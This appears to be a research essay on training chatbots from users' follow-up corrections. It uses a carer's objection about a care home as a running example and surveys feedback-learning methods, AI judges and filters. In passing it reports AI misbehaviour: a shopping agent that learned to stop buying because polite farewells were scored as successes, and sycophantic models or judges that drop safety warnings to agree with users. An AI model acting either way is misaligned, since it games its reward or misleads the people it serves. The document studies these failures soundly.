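Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the open model Mixtral to search the LMSYS conversations for feedback. It extracted 173,859 pieces, with about 15 complaints for every piece of praise. In a hand-labelled sample, only 43% of what it extracted was correct, but it never confused praise with complaints, and this method needs only that distinction.

They then fine-tuned three models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 7 billion parameters, on 8,448 examples of answers that users had praised. A human annotator compared 100 pairs of answers for each model without knowing which version wrote each answer. The fine-tuned versions won 69%, 81.5% and 77% of the comparisons.

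The original models had learned only to predict text, so almost any training on conversations would probably have helped. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest model on random chats, GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned version to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version that learned from praise. The praise therefore explains only a small part of the improvement.

They also trained on complaints using KTO, a method that makes a model more likely to give answers marked good and less likely to give answers marked bad. This raised the win rate from 78% to 79%.

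If the carer writes "No, I owe her this", KTO would treat the whole care-home answer as bad. Training would discourage "get your life back", but also any sensible warning in the same answer about leaving her mother alone at night. It would use neither her reason nor the plan she wanted. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used only complaints that pointed out a problem directly, and left out rephrased requests, which would include many reframings.

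### Writing a better answer from the complaint

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, kept more of the message. They started with 148,715 WildChat conversations that had more than one turn and used GPT-4 to build training pairs:

1. GPT-4 finds a message that shows dissatisfaction.
2. It summarises what the user wanted, for example "The user wants to care for her mother at home."
3. It writes a new answer, with the summary as an instruction.
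4. The new answer becomes the preferred one, and the answer that drew the complaint becomes the rejected one.

This produced a dataset of 20,281 examples. The researchers fine-tuned models on the preferred answers, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

The prompt in each pair ends before the user objects. A pair built from the carer's objection would therefore teach the model to plan home care in its first answer, so that later users like her would not need to object. It would also teach the model to do this for users who ask the same question but would welcome a care home.

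GPT-4 looked for nine signs of dissatisfaction, including factual errors, missing detail and poor style, but none specifically about values. Shi and colleagues wanted the model to learn the most common preferences, not those of individuals. They built their test set from requests and preferences that resembled many others, so a model could do well on it without learning anything about an unusual view of family duty.

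Training on these pairs raised the small model Phi 3 from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares models' answers to general requests. But Phi 3 reached 32.5% with pairs that GPT-4 had written and judged without user feedback. Another model, Qwen 2, did slightly better without the feedback (40.6% against 39.4%), so much of the benefit probably came from GPT-4's writing.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite its answers using the user's follow-up message. They also gave it a "persona", a summary of up to five points, drawn from the user's conversations, about how that user likes the assistant to respond. Training with the persona in the prompt links what the model learns to a kind of user, which could keep the carer's preference for home care from becoming the model's default for everyone.

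However, the personas may capture tastes better than values. Jin and colleagues looked most closely at preferences for expert or simple, long or short, formal or casual, and structured or free-form answers. The carer's persona might record that she likes short answers but leave out her belief that children should look after their parents.

The researchers used the model o3 to compare answers from Llama 3.1 8B with ChatGPT's original answers. Llama's win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0% after training on rewrites based on the user's complaint, or to 54.9% when it also saw the persona. After training on answers it had rewritten without seeing the complaint, its win rate was 46.3%. The complaint therefore accounted for 5.7 points of the 19.5-point gain.

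The method's instructions for rewriting could distort a value correction. They require the model to follow safety and ethical guidelines "even if the user suggests otherwise". This guards against harmful requests, but a model that wrongly treats home care as unsafe could keep recommending a care home.

Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on ChatGPT's output, but kept the users' original messages. The carer's message "stop calling it a burden" could therefore follow an answer that never used the word "burden".

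They found user feedback noisy, and most of the improvement disappeared without their quality filters. Researchers disagree about how much of this feedback is noise. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) claims in its title that the feedback is valuable.

Jin and colleagues also tested vague complaints on maths problems, using simulated users who pointed to the first wrong step without correcting it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. A model can often work out the right step from such a hint, but it can't infer from "That is not how I see it" that the carer sees her role as a duty.

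### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a rewritten answer. Chatbots can often improve an answer once they have the user's objection. The researchers' method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), trains a model to behave as it would with the objection in its prompt, even when the objection is absent. It works as follows:

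1. Take the conversation so far, the answer and the user's next message.
2. Go through the answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and calculate the probability that the model gives each token.
3. Add the user's message to the prompt, with an instruction to use it as a guide, and calculate the same model's probabilities for the same tokens.
4. Compare the two probabilities to get a score for each token, called its advantage.
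5. Adjust the model so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages become less likely when the follow-up message is absent.

The advantage is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

A(token) = log [p(token | context, follow-up) / p(token | context)]

Here the context is the conversation so far plus the part of the answer that comes before the token.

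Suppose the care-home answer also calls looking after the mother a "burden", and the carer replies, "Looking after her is my duty, so plan on her staying here." The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Token in the answer | Without her reply | With her reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "burden" | 0.20 | 0.02 | −2.3 |
| "home", in "a care home" | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.6 |
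| "nurse", in "a visiting nurse" | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.9 |
| "her" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

For "burden", the calculation is log(0.02 / 0.20) = log(0.1) ≈ −2.3. A thumbs-down would count against the whole answer, but SDPO can discourage the word "burden" while encouraging the suggestion of a visiting nurse.

The same training can be described as closing the gap between two sets of probabilities, one without the follow-up and one with it. At each position in the answer, the gap is:

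KL = the sum, over every possible token, of p(token | context) × log [p(token | context) / p(token | context, follow-up)]

If "burden" and "duty" were the only possible words, and seeing her reply raised the probability of "duty" from 0.80 to 0.98, the gap would be 0.20 × log(0.20 / 0.02) + 0.80 × log(0.80 / 0.98), or about 0.30. It would reach zero once the model gave "burden" a 2% chance without seeing her reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that adjusting each token's probability according to its advantage closes this gap on average.

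They also link the method to what users want. Under idealised assumptions, the average advantage of a whole answer equals its value to the user, minus a term that keeps the probabilities consistent. These assumptions include that users tend to choose follow-up messages that serve their interests, and that the model treats each message as evidence and updates its answer by the rules of probability.

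Real models can fall well short of the second assumption. If a model apologises and repeats itself, its probabilities may hardly change after the carer objects, so training would teach it little. If it gives in without good reason, the warning about leaving her mother alone at night could get negative advantages, and training would then make that warning less likely for other families too.

How specifically users word an objection probably matters as well. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared types of feedback on a model's reasoning. Self-distillation with comments on individual steps beat training with a right-or-wrong reward by 16.11 percentage points and self-distillation with a reference solution by 5.27 points. By analogy, "Stop calling it a burden" should teach a model more than "That is not how I see it", though Kara and Ersoy did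 not test objections about values.

### What the training changed

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four open models on 14,000 conversations from the WildFeedback collection. The conversations contained about 50,000 interactions, each made up of a context, an answer and a follow-up message. Other models had written the answers. The table shows scores before and after training for two of the four trained models.

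| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | General requests | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| IFEval | Instructions a program can check | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | Maths and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | Creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

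The only clear decline was on hard prompts for Qwen3-4B, the smaller Qwen model. The two versions of Olmo 3 7B mostly made small gains. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on random WildChat conversations instead, it improved less on general requests, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

The gains did not come from copying the original answers. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate them cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

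These benchmarks measure instruction-following, general quality and knowledge, not whether a model respects users' values. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer about whether water is wet and complains when the model replies "YES, water is wet". A model that learned to leave out the extra words could score better on IFEval and still give carers advice that clashes with their values, such as telling them to get their lives back.

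### Simulated users with simple tastes

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether SDPO could adapt a model to one person. They used Qwen3-8B to simulate a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and trained Qwen3-4B on the simulated user's replies. The trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. When they reversed the simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted.

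In a longer test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user, and the researchers introduced three new preferences one at a time, each for 500 interactions. The preferences included avoiding emojis and leaving out filler praise such as "Good question." Qwen3-8B learned the new preferences without losing the earlier ones.

These preferences are tastes rather than values, and the judge was instructed to consider only style, tone, formatting, length and complexity. It would therefore ignore whether a plan treated care as a duty or a burden. The tests show that SDPO can learn a consistent preference quickly, but a sense of family duty may affect only a few of a person's requests, and each in a different way.

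The simulated users also made learning easier. They were told to comment briefly and only on the chosen preference, whereas a real user might ignore one offensive answer and object to the next. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real feedback in two other datasets. A model judged the first piece of feedback on each task to be relevant, specific and usable in 97.0% of simulated cases but only 50.4% of real ones.

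### A lesson for one user or for everyone

A follow-up message can correct a mistake that would matter to anyone, or add a preference that matters only to some people. Li and colleagues try to separate the two with SLIFT, a method that splits each message into points and gives each point one of three labels. The examples show how SLIFT might label the carer's replies to a care plan.

| Label | Meaning | Possible example |
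|---|---|---|
| Fix | Every fully valid answer to the original request must do this | "Your plan ignores her dementia" |
| Spec | This suits the request, but a valid answer could leave it out | "Plan on her staying here" |
| Null | The point is unclear, conflicts with the request, asks for something separate or reacts without requesting a change | "That is not how I see it" |

Fixes change the model's default answers through a version of SDPO. Specs train a second component that determines whether to revise a finished answer. Nulls contribute nothing to training. Qwen3-8B labelled 37.7% of the points from real conversations as Nulls.

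An objection that only rejects the model's view would therefore probably be lost, even though it is a clear repair. "Plan on her staying here" would be kept, but the model should apply it later only if something in the new request or answer makes it relevant. The instructions rule out assuming "an unobserved user preference". This protects families who want a care home, but other carers who share this user's view would still have to state it.

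Training Qwen3-8B with SLIFT on 15,000 real interactions raised its AlpacaEval score from 44.5 to 47.7. When Li and colleagues used SDPO on the same data, the score fell to 41.8, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues had found that SDPO improved the same model. Li and colleagues used a different sample of conversations and trained a small add-on to the model, so the two SDPO results are not directly comparable. They suggest that SDPO's benefits depend on the data and the training set-up.

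### Training while people use the model

Most of these experiments used stored conversations, but *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an open-source system, can train a personal AI agent while someone uses it. A separate model reads each reply from the user and scores the agent's previous action +1, −1 or 0. If the reply contains a useful correction, the model also turns it into a short hint.

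Training combines the vote, which makes the whole response more or less likely, with the hint, which guides individual tokens, much as the follow-up message does in SDPO. "That is not how I see it" might produce only a −1 vote, while "Plan on her staying here" could also produce a hint. If nobody else used the carer's agent, it could learn to assume home care without affecting other families.

Wang and colleagues tested personal agents with simulated users from different professions, and the agents adapted to a user's preferences within about 10.3 sessions. The system is designed for everyday use, but these simulations don't show how it would handle real disagreements over values. The published experiments also don't establish whether major commercial chatbots learn from follow-up messages in this way. OpenAI used thumbs ratings to train GPT-4o, but these are a simpler kind of feedback.

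### Reframings that look like new requests

Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the messages in WildChat. It classified 40.40% as new requests, a category that includes substantial changes to the original request, and 26.51% as further attempts with feedback. Only the further attempts with feedback led to rewritten answers. A message such as "Suppose she lives with us. Plan the week" could fall into either category.

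Feedback can be hard to distinguish from a new task. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes there see it. Jin and colleagues count the second question as feedback because it shows which perspective the user cares about. By the same reasoning, the carer's reframing should count too, but GPT-4o might just as easily classify it as a new task.

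SDPO doesn't need to sort messages this way. When a user asks for an email and then types "What is 27*4?", the advantages are close to zero, so the unrelated question has little effect on training. The carer's reframing is closely related to her first request, so it would probably shift the model towards home care.

Training on the reframing could still lead the model to wrongly assume that other people's mothers live with them. The user's first request did not mention where her mother would live, so recommending a care home may have been reasonable.

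### Silent exits and polite thanks

A user who closes the window provides no follow-up message. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to leave out about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 WildFeedback conversations because they ended after one answer. If a user corrects a chatbot's letter by hand, the original and corrected versions could make a useful training pair, but only if the developer had both.

Jin and colleagues' second method can learn from requests without follow-ups. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model uses the persona to choose the best and worst as a training pair. On a test of personalisation, this method reached a win rate of 61.0%, compared with 52.7% for a similar method without personas. It could help a carer who left without objecting, if her other conversations had shown what she valued. But the researchers kept only users with at least three conversations and meaningful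 feedback, which would exclude anyone who always left in silence.

Polite exits can be worse than silence because a training system may treat them as praise. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a small model shopped for simulated users and trained each night on the attempts that a second model judged successful. The second model's input included the user's request and reaction but not the purchase.

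In three of five two-week runs, the shopping model almost stopped buying things after the first night. The judge had counted between one and three polite farewells as successes, including one that began "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The model had bought nothing in these cases, but it was trained on them as successes.

Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of five runs avoided the collapse and scored 53 to 60 out of 100 after two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. In those runs, the judge accepted few failures but also few lessons of any kind. Runs that learned from the true outcomes averaged about 62.

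In a separate customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the model had completed their tasks. The judge read their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose for training were failures. Training could go wrong in the same way if a carer thanks a chatbot before she has seen how its advice works out.

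## How to test whether a value correction survives filters, reward models and judges

Researchers disagree about whether users' follow-up messages are worth training on. In 2025, Liu and colleagues called them a noisy learning signal. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the messages are useful and that the usual evaluations don't show this. Neither paper separates value corrections from other kinds of feedback, so their results apply to value corrections only by inference.

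### The case that feedback is noisy

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 complaints from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1,000 from WildChat. GPT-4o mini, which is stronger than most of the models in those logs, wrote two new answers to the request behind each complaint, one after seeing only the request and one after also seeing the original answer and the complaint.

A reward model compared the answers in pairs, once with the complaint added to the request and once without. Liu and colleagues also compared the original chatbot's first answer with the one it gave after the complaint. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the answer named first in each row.

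| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot's second answer against its first | 58% | 25% | 74% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini's answer using the complaint against the original chatbot's first | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini's answer using the complaint against its answer from the request alone | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

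In the first row, the two answers stay the same and only the part of the conversation given to the reward model changes. When that part included the complaint in the LMSYS conversations, the model scored the revised answer higher 58% of the time. When it didn't, the model scored the answer the user had complained about higher three times out of four.

The same could easily happen to the carer's correction. Her opening request contains no sign that she would prefer a week of care at home to a list of care homes, so a reward model that sees only that request has no basis for scoring the corrected plan higher.

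Some of the drop may occur because a second answer often makes sense only as a reply to the message before it. If a user asks for a missing step and the chatbot supplies just that step, the reply addresses the complaint but answers the original request poorly. An opening apology would also look odd without the complaint. The 25% may therefore reflect badly fitting replies as well as lost information.

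The last row of the table is the main reason to doubt the value of feedback. Even with the complaint included in its input, the reward model preferred the answer that used the complaint slightly less than half the time. GPT-4o mini did about as well when it ignored the complaint and wrote a new answer.

### What happened in training

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on GPT-4o mini's answers to 20,000 conversations. GPT-4 graded the tuned models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 questions from the harder WildBench. These are the scores after training on WildChat conversations.

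| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO, using only praise or complaint | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, but written using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

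Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench. But on WildBench it did much worse than ignoring the complaint, and it left Vicuna with a lower score than it started with.

One explanation Liu and colleagues suggest is that WildBench requests are longer and more precise. A model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow explicit instructions less closely. The same could happen with values. After training on many messages like the carer's, a model might steer towards home care when someone has plainly asked for a list of care homes.

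These scores measure the general quality of answers to new questions, not whether the training helped the people who complained or anyone who shares their values.

### The case that the judges are at fault

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revised answers without training a model on them. They used 1,000 real complaints and 2,000 answers containing planted errors, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing safety condition in a database command. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B each revised every answer, with and without the feedback. The researchers told both models not to refer to the earlier answer, which should prevent stray apologies from affecting the comparison.

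Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had resolved the complaint. In a separate evaluation, it chose the better of the two revisions without being given the complaint. The table shows the results for real conversations.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Issues resolved with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with feedback | 32.5% | 35.0% |
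| Judge preferred the revision made without feedback | 55.4% | 51.8% |

Feedback helped both models fix more problems, but the judge usually preferred the revisions made without it. This preference is not always a mistake, because when both revisions fix the problem, the one made without feedback may be better in other ways.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where only the revision made with feedback had resolved the issue. The judge chose that revision in just 34% of the 215 such cases for the large model and 54% of the 274 for the small one.

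The planted errors help explain why. When the judge compared a sound answer with a copy that differed only in the error, it chose the sound one at least 96% of the time. But when the large model fixed an error with feedback and failed to fix it without, the judge chose the fixed version 54.6% of the time. The revisions made without feedback also contained more style changes, and the judge seems to have given polish too much weight.

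The judge also did worse on problems that a model could not solve unaided. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash judged revisions written by the smaller model. It chose the correct one 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without feedback and 72.2% when it needed the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that the judge's failures may be a sign that feedback contains information the model lacks.

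This would make value corrections especially hard to judge, because the carer's sense of duty is just such information.

Vague complaints still helped with the planted errors. The small model fixed about 49% without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was and 81% when told how to fix it. A complaint like "That is not how I see it" falls somewhere in the middle of this scale, though vague complaints about values probably help less than those about facts.

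### What a judge needs to see

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, studied this problem more generally by varying what they showed AI judges on seven benchmarks. In one experiment, a model's first answers met 84% of the constraints in the instructions. After the model revised them using reports from a judge that couldn't see the instructions, they met 70%. They met 87% when the model was told to revise without a report, and 90% when it was given an accurate list of failures.

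The harm was nearly as great when the judge was given the user's request but not the constraints. This is like giving a judge the carer's opening request but not her correction. Using a better judge did not solve the problem either. On a test of spotting unsupported claims, where 0.5 is chance, the best judge without the source material scored 0.587 and the worst judge with it scored 0.775.

Kumar and colleagues studied factual support and explicit constraints, which are easier to check than respect for a value. But their result is a good reason for developers to include the user's correction when judging an answer that should respect it.

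A judge that is shown the correction may make a different mistake and reward a plan that gives in to the user and drops the warning about the nights. A judge needs both the user's values and the relevant facts.

Ordinary benchmark scores are little help in predicting how a reward model will handle a value correction. According to *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), standard tests mostly measure general qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, and overlook preferences that depend on the user.

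### Doubts about the reply

The figures of 34% and 54% depend on correct verdicts about which revisions had resolved the complaint. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked those verdicts by hand, agreement (kappa) was 0.81 on the planted errors but only 0.24 on 63 real cases. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes could therefore be mistakes in the verdicts used to select the cases.

Kappa may be low here partly because one label is much more common than the other. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators agreed 75.8% of the time on whether a response left out needed information, but kappa was just 0.120, largely because they seldom marked an omission. If both sets of labels in the feedback study marked 80% of the real cases as resolved, a kappa of 0.24 would correspond to about 76% agreement:

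- Agreement expected by chance: 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68
- Actual agreement: 0.68 + 0.24 × (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.76

Even on that favourable assumption, the labels would conflict in about a quarter of cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call this measure an approximation for real conversations, because many complaints don't indicate what a correct revision would contain.

Their reply also leaves part of the earlier result unexplained. The judge that chose between revisions was never given the complaint. The reward model that Liu and colleagues used was given it in half of the tests, and still didn't score the answers that used it higher. That reward model was older, and the complaints included many that Don-Yehiya and colleagues would have filtered out, so the two results are hard to compare. A test that could settle this would give a current judge the complaint and have it compare both kinds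 of revision on unfiltered feedback.

The evidence from training is also divided. Kleine Buening and colleagues improved general benchmark scores by self-distilling on conversations without first removing the noise. It is reasonably clear that hiding a complaint from a judge biases the comparison against answers that respond to it, but uncertain how much the complaint adds once the judge can see it.

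### Filtering for complaints that apply to everyone

Before testing the revisions, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to filter the real feedback. They kept the complaints that the model classified as useful for improving the answer for another user asking the same question. The filter kept 47.9% and rejected the rest as subjective or specific to one person.

The instructions defined a relevant complaint as one that identifies a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety issue or missing crucial information. Irrelevant complaints included "I don't like your tone", "Make it shorter" and anything specific to the user's circumstances that might make the answer worse for other people.

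In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that such feedback might help personalise answers, but think it should not be used to train a model for everyone. The filter would reject the complaint whether the user eats vegan food for taste or health, or because they believe killing animals is wrong.

The table shows how it might label messages from the carer. These are predictions from the instructions, not results.

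| Message | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "That home closed last year" | Relevant | It identifies a factual error |
| "Your plan leaves her alone at night" | Relevant | It identifies a safety issue |
| "Stop calling it a burden" | Irrelevant | It looks like a complaint about tone |
| "Looking after her is my duty, so plan on her staying here" | Irrelevant | It concerns this user's circumstances |
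| "Don't assume every carer wants to be free" | Unclear | It applies to other users but fits none of the four definitions of relevance |

The filter would keep the two corrections that don't involve values and probably discard most of those that do. The last message is particularly hard to classify because the user objects on behalf of other people as well as herself. The same is true of a complaint about a misogynistic remark, which one model might label a safety issue and another a dislike of the chatbot's tone.

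A human annotator reviewed 165 of the filter's decisions and marked 86.1% correct, 7.3% incorrect and the rest unfamiliar. The annotator used the same definitions as the model, so the check shows that the model mostly applied the rule as intended. It doesn't test whether the rule is a good one for value corrections.

The filter also limits the paper's evidence that feedback is useful, because that evidence comes from complaints that passed, which are probably the ones least like value corrections.

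### Whose corrections should change a shared model?

Developers have good reasons to keep many value corrections out of a shared model, because other users often want something different. Many families want a care home for a relative, and most people who ask for a pasta recipe don't want a vegan one.

A user's values can also be harmful. Someone who objects when a chatbot disagrees with their racist remark is correcting it on the basis of a value. Liu and colleagues found users praising models for complying with improper requests, and other users presumably complain when a model refuses. A developer who trained on every objection would let these users weaken the model's safeguards for everyone else.

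Users who object to an answer may not represent everyone it offended. Training on their corrections would favour those who are confident, persistent or fond of arguing.

But the shared model still favors some values if the corrections are rejected. For example, "So you can get your life back" already expresses a view about what carers want. If a filter treats the answer as normal and the user's objection as subjective, it removes the user's values from the training data and leaves the model's original values in place.

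The models that do the filtering may have value biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on different base models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different bases while controlling the source and amount of preference data. A filter built on a language model could be similarly biased in which complaints it classifies as universal, though the paper did not test filters.

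Research on raters also suggests that removing disagreement can discard useful information. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement in ratings. Training that kept every rating reduced a measure of toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, and requiring full consensus did worst, reducing it by only 0.039. Toxicity ratings are not value corrections, but a filter that keeps only what everyone would accept resembles the consensus rule.

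*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that differences in people's preferences reflect the diversity of human values, not annotation errors. This is a sound objection to calling all subjective feedback noise, but it doesn't mean that every preference should change how the model answers everyone.

A personal correction can also contain a general lesson. "Plan on her staying here" would be a bad rule to apply to all users, but the exchange shows that the original answer made an assumption the request did not support. The shared model could learn to ask where the mother will live, or to describe both options without calling either one freedom. Either change would help the carer without imposing her view on other users.

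A filter that reads one message at a time will often miss problems that only show up across many corrections. One objection to a phrase may look like a personal preference, but 50 similar objections suggest that the phrase itself is at fault. It would be better to group related corrections before deciding which are personal, and then to ask separately whether everyone should get the answer the user wanted and whether anyone should get an answer that makes the assumption the user objected to.

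Fan et al. and Arzberger et al. favour giving users more influence over how models behave. Giving them that influence is easier to defend if a correction can count as evidence about an answer without automatically becoming a rule for everyone.

### Where a correction could go

A developer could save a correction in that user's personal memory, or change its public principles in response, instead of training the shared model on the correction or discarding it.

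| Destination | Who it affects | What it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, the numbers training adjusts | Everyone who uses the model | Errors and assumptions that should not appear in anyone's answer | One group's values become the default |
| Personal memory | The user who made the correction | Values and circumstances particular to that user | The model applies them too widely or tries too hard to agree |
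| Public principles | Everyone, once training puts the principles into practice | General rules about handling differences in values | The developer decides whose objections lead to a rule |

#### Personal memory

Personal memory is the natural place for "Looking after her is my duty", since storing it there leaves other users' answers unchanged.

*UPSHIFT* (2026) tested a related method that derives a "preference direction" from a user's past conversations and uses it to steer the model's answers. The researchers built 40 simulated users from profiles of real people and generated 60 conversations for each. A judge model that could see the user's profile then chose between steered and ordinary answers on ten new topics per user. The results gave some evidence that what the method learned carried over to new topics.

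This is encouraging, particularly because the judge had the information it needed. But one model simulated the users and another judged on their behalf, so the test can't show whether real people would feel that the chatbot respected their values. Memory is also a poor solution when many users need the same correction, because each of them still has to make it. Hundreds of carers, for example, might each have to tell a chatbot to stop calling their parents a burden.

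#### Public principles

OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

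Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection of the Model Spec on how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. Users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it should not adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it. Under these rules, a chatbot could use the carer's stated sense of duty when making a plan, but should not assume from her age or religion that she has one.

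The Spec also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model can raise something the user may have overlooked, but should leave the decision to the user. This seems to rule out quietly planning for a care home on the assumption that the carer will be grateful later. It would still allow the model to explain the risk of leaving her mother alone at night.

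Broad principles leave a lot to interpretation. A principle of faithfulness to intent could support following the carer's correction at once, while a principle of care could support questioning a dangerous plan. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having answers so obvious that they teach little about difficult cases. Real value corrections could supply harder examples.

People can at least see a rule in a public document and argue against it, which they can't do with a change hidden in a model's weights. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the Spec's balance. But OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries, and a carer who objects in a chat has not necessarily taken part in that consultation. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the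 Spec, so a good principle does not guarantee a better answer.

Developers can use the three destinations together. The carer's belief in duty belongs in the chatbot's memory of her. Leaving out a plan for the night was a mistake that the shared model should learn to avoid. Her objection to "get your life back" could support a public principle against assuming what carers want, and developers could then use examples of that principle in training.

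### A proposed audit

The audit proposed below, which nobody has yet run, is meant to find where value corrections disappear between a conversation and a training set. A researcher would need 200 corrections, coded with the procedure described earlier. Such corrections are rare in public logs, so the best source may be users who agree to share a conversation and explain what they objected to.

1. **Prepare the cases.** Two coders confirm that each follow-up message is a value correction. They also mark any that ask for something harmful, since a filter should get credit for removing those.
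2. **Write a corrected answer.** A model revises the original answer using the follow-up message. The revision must make sense on its own and must not apologise. The user, or both coders, confirm that it resolves the clash and keeps any important warning. If it doesn't, someone rewrites it.
3. **Score both answers twice.** A reward model or judge compares the original and corrected answers, first with the follow-up message and then without it. The researcher randomises their order and records how often the corrected answer wins.
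4. **Count what each filter keeps.** The 200 messages go through every filter in the order the developer uses them. These might include a feedback detector, a test of whether the complaint applies to everyone, and a check on quality.
5. **Repeat with factual corrections.** Another 200 cases in which users corrected facts go through the same steps. Without them, the researcher can't tell whether the system loses value corrections in particular or feedback in general.

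The researcher should use at least two reward models built on different base models, in case one favours the values in the corrected answers. To help detect sycophancy, each request should also have a third answer that gives the user what she asked for but leaves out a warning that still applies. If the judge ranks this answer above the corrected one when shown the follow-up message, it is rewarding agreement at the expense of the facts.

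Here is what the count might look like, with invented numbers. The last row covers only the messages that passed both filters.

| Stage | Value corrections | Factual corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Collected by the researcher | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged as feedback by the detector | 90 | 130 |
| Judged to apply to every user | 18 | 104 |
| Corrected answer wins with the follow-up hidden | 6 | 70 |

3% of the value corrections survive, compared with 35% of the factual ones. The detector misses more than half of the value corrections, and the next filter removes 80% of the rest. Replacing the judge would help little here unless the developer also changed the filters or sent the rejected messages somewhere else, such as personal memory.

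The researcher should still score all 200 pairs in step 3, including those the filters reject. The results would suggest different remedies:

| How often the corrected answer wins | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Often with the follow-up, rarely without it | The judge lacks the user's reason | Include the follow-up when scoring |
| Rarely in both cases | The judge may favour other values or a more polished style | Compare other judges and match the answers' style |
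| Often in both cases | The judge is probably not where the corrections are lost | Look at the filters |

With 200 cases, the margin of error for a percentage near 50% is about seven points either way, at the usual 95% confidence level:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.069

If the corrected answer won 58% of the comparisons, the likely range would be about 51% to 65%, or seven points either way. If a filter kept 47.9% of the 200 messages and only those were scored, about 96 would remain and the margin would grow to ten points. The margin would also be about ten points for the difference in win rate between the value corrections and the factual ones.

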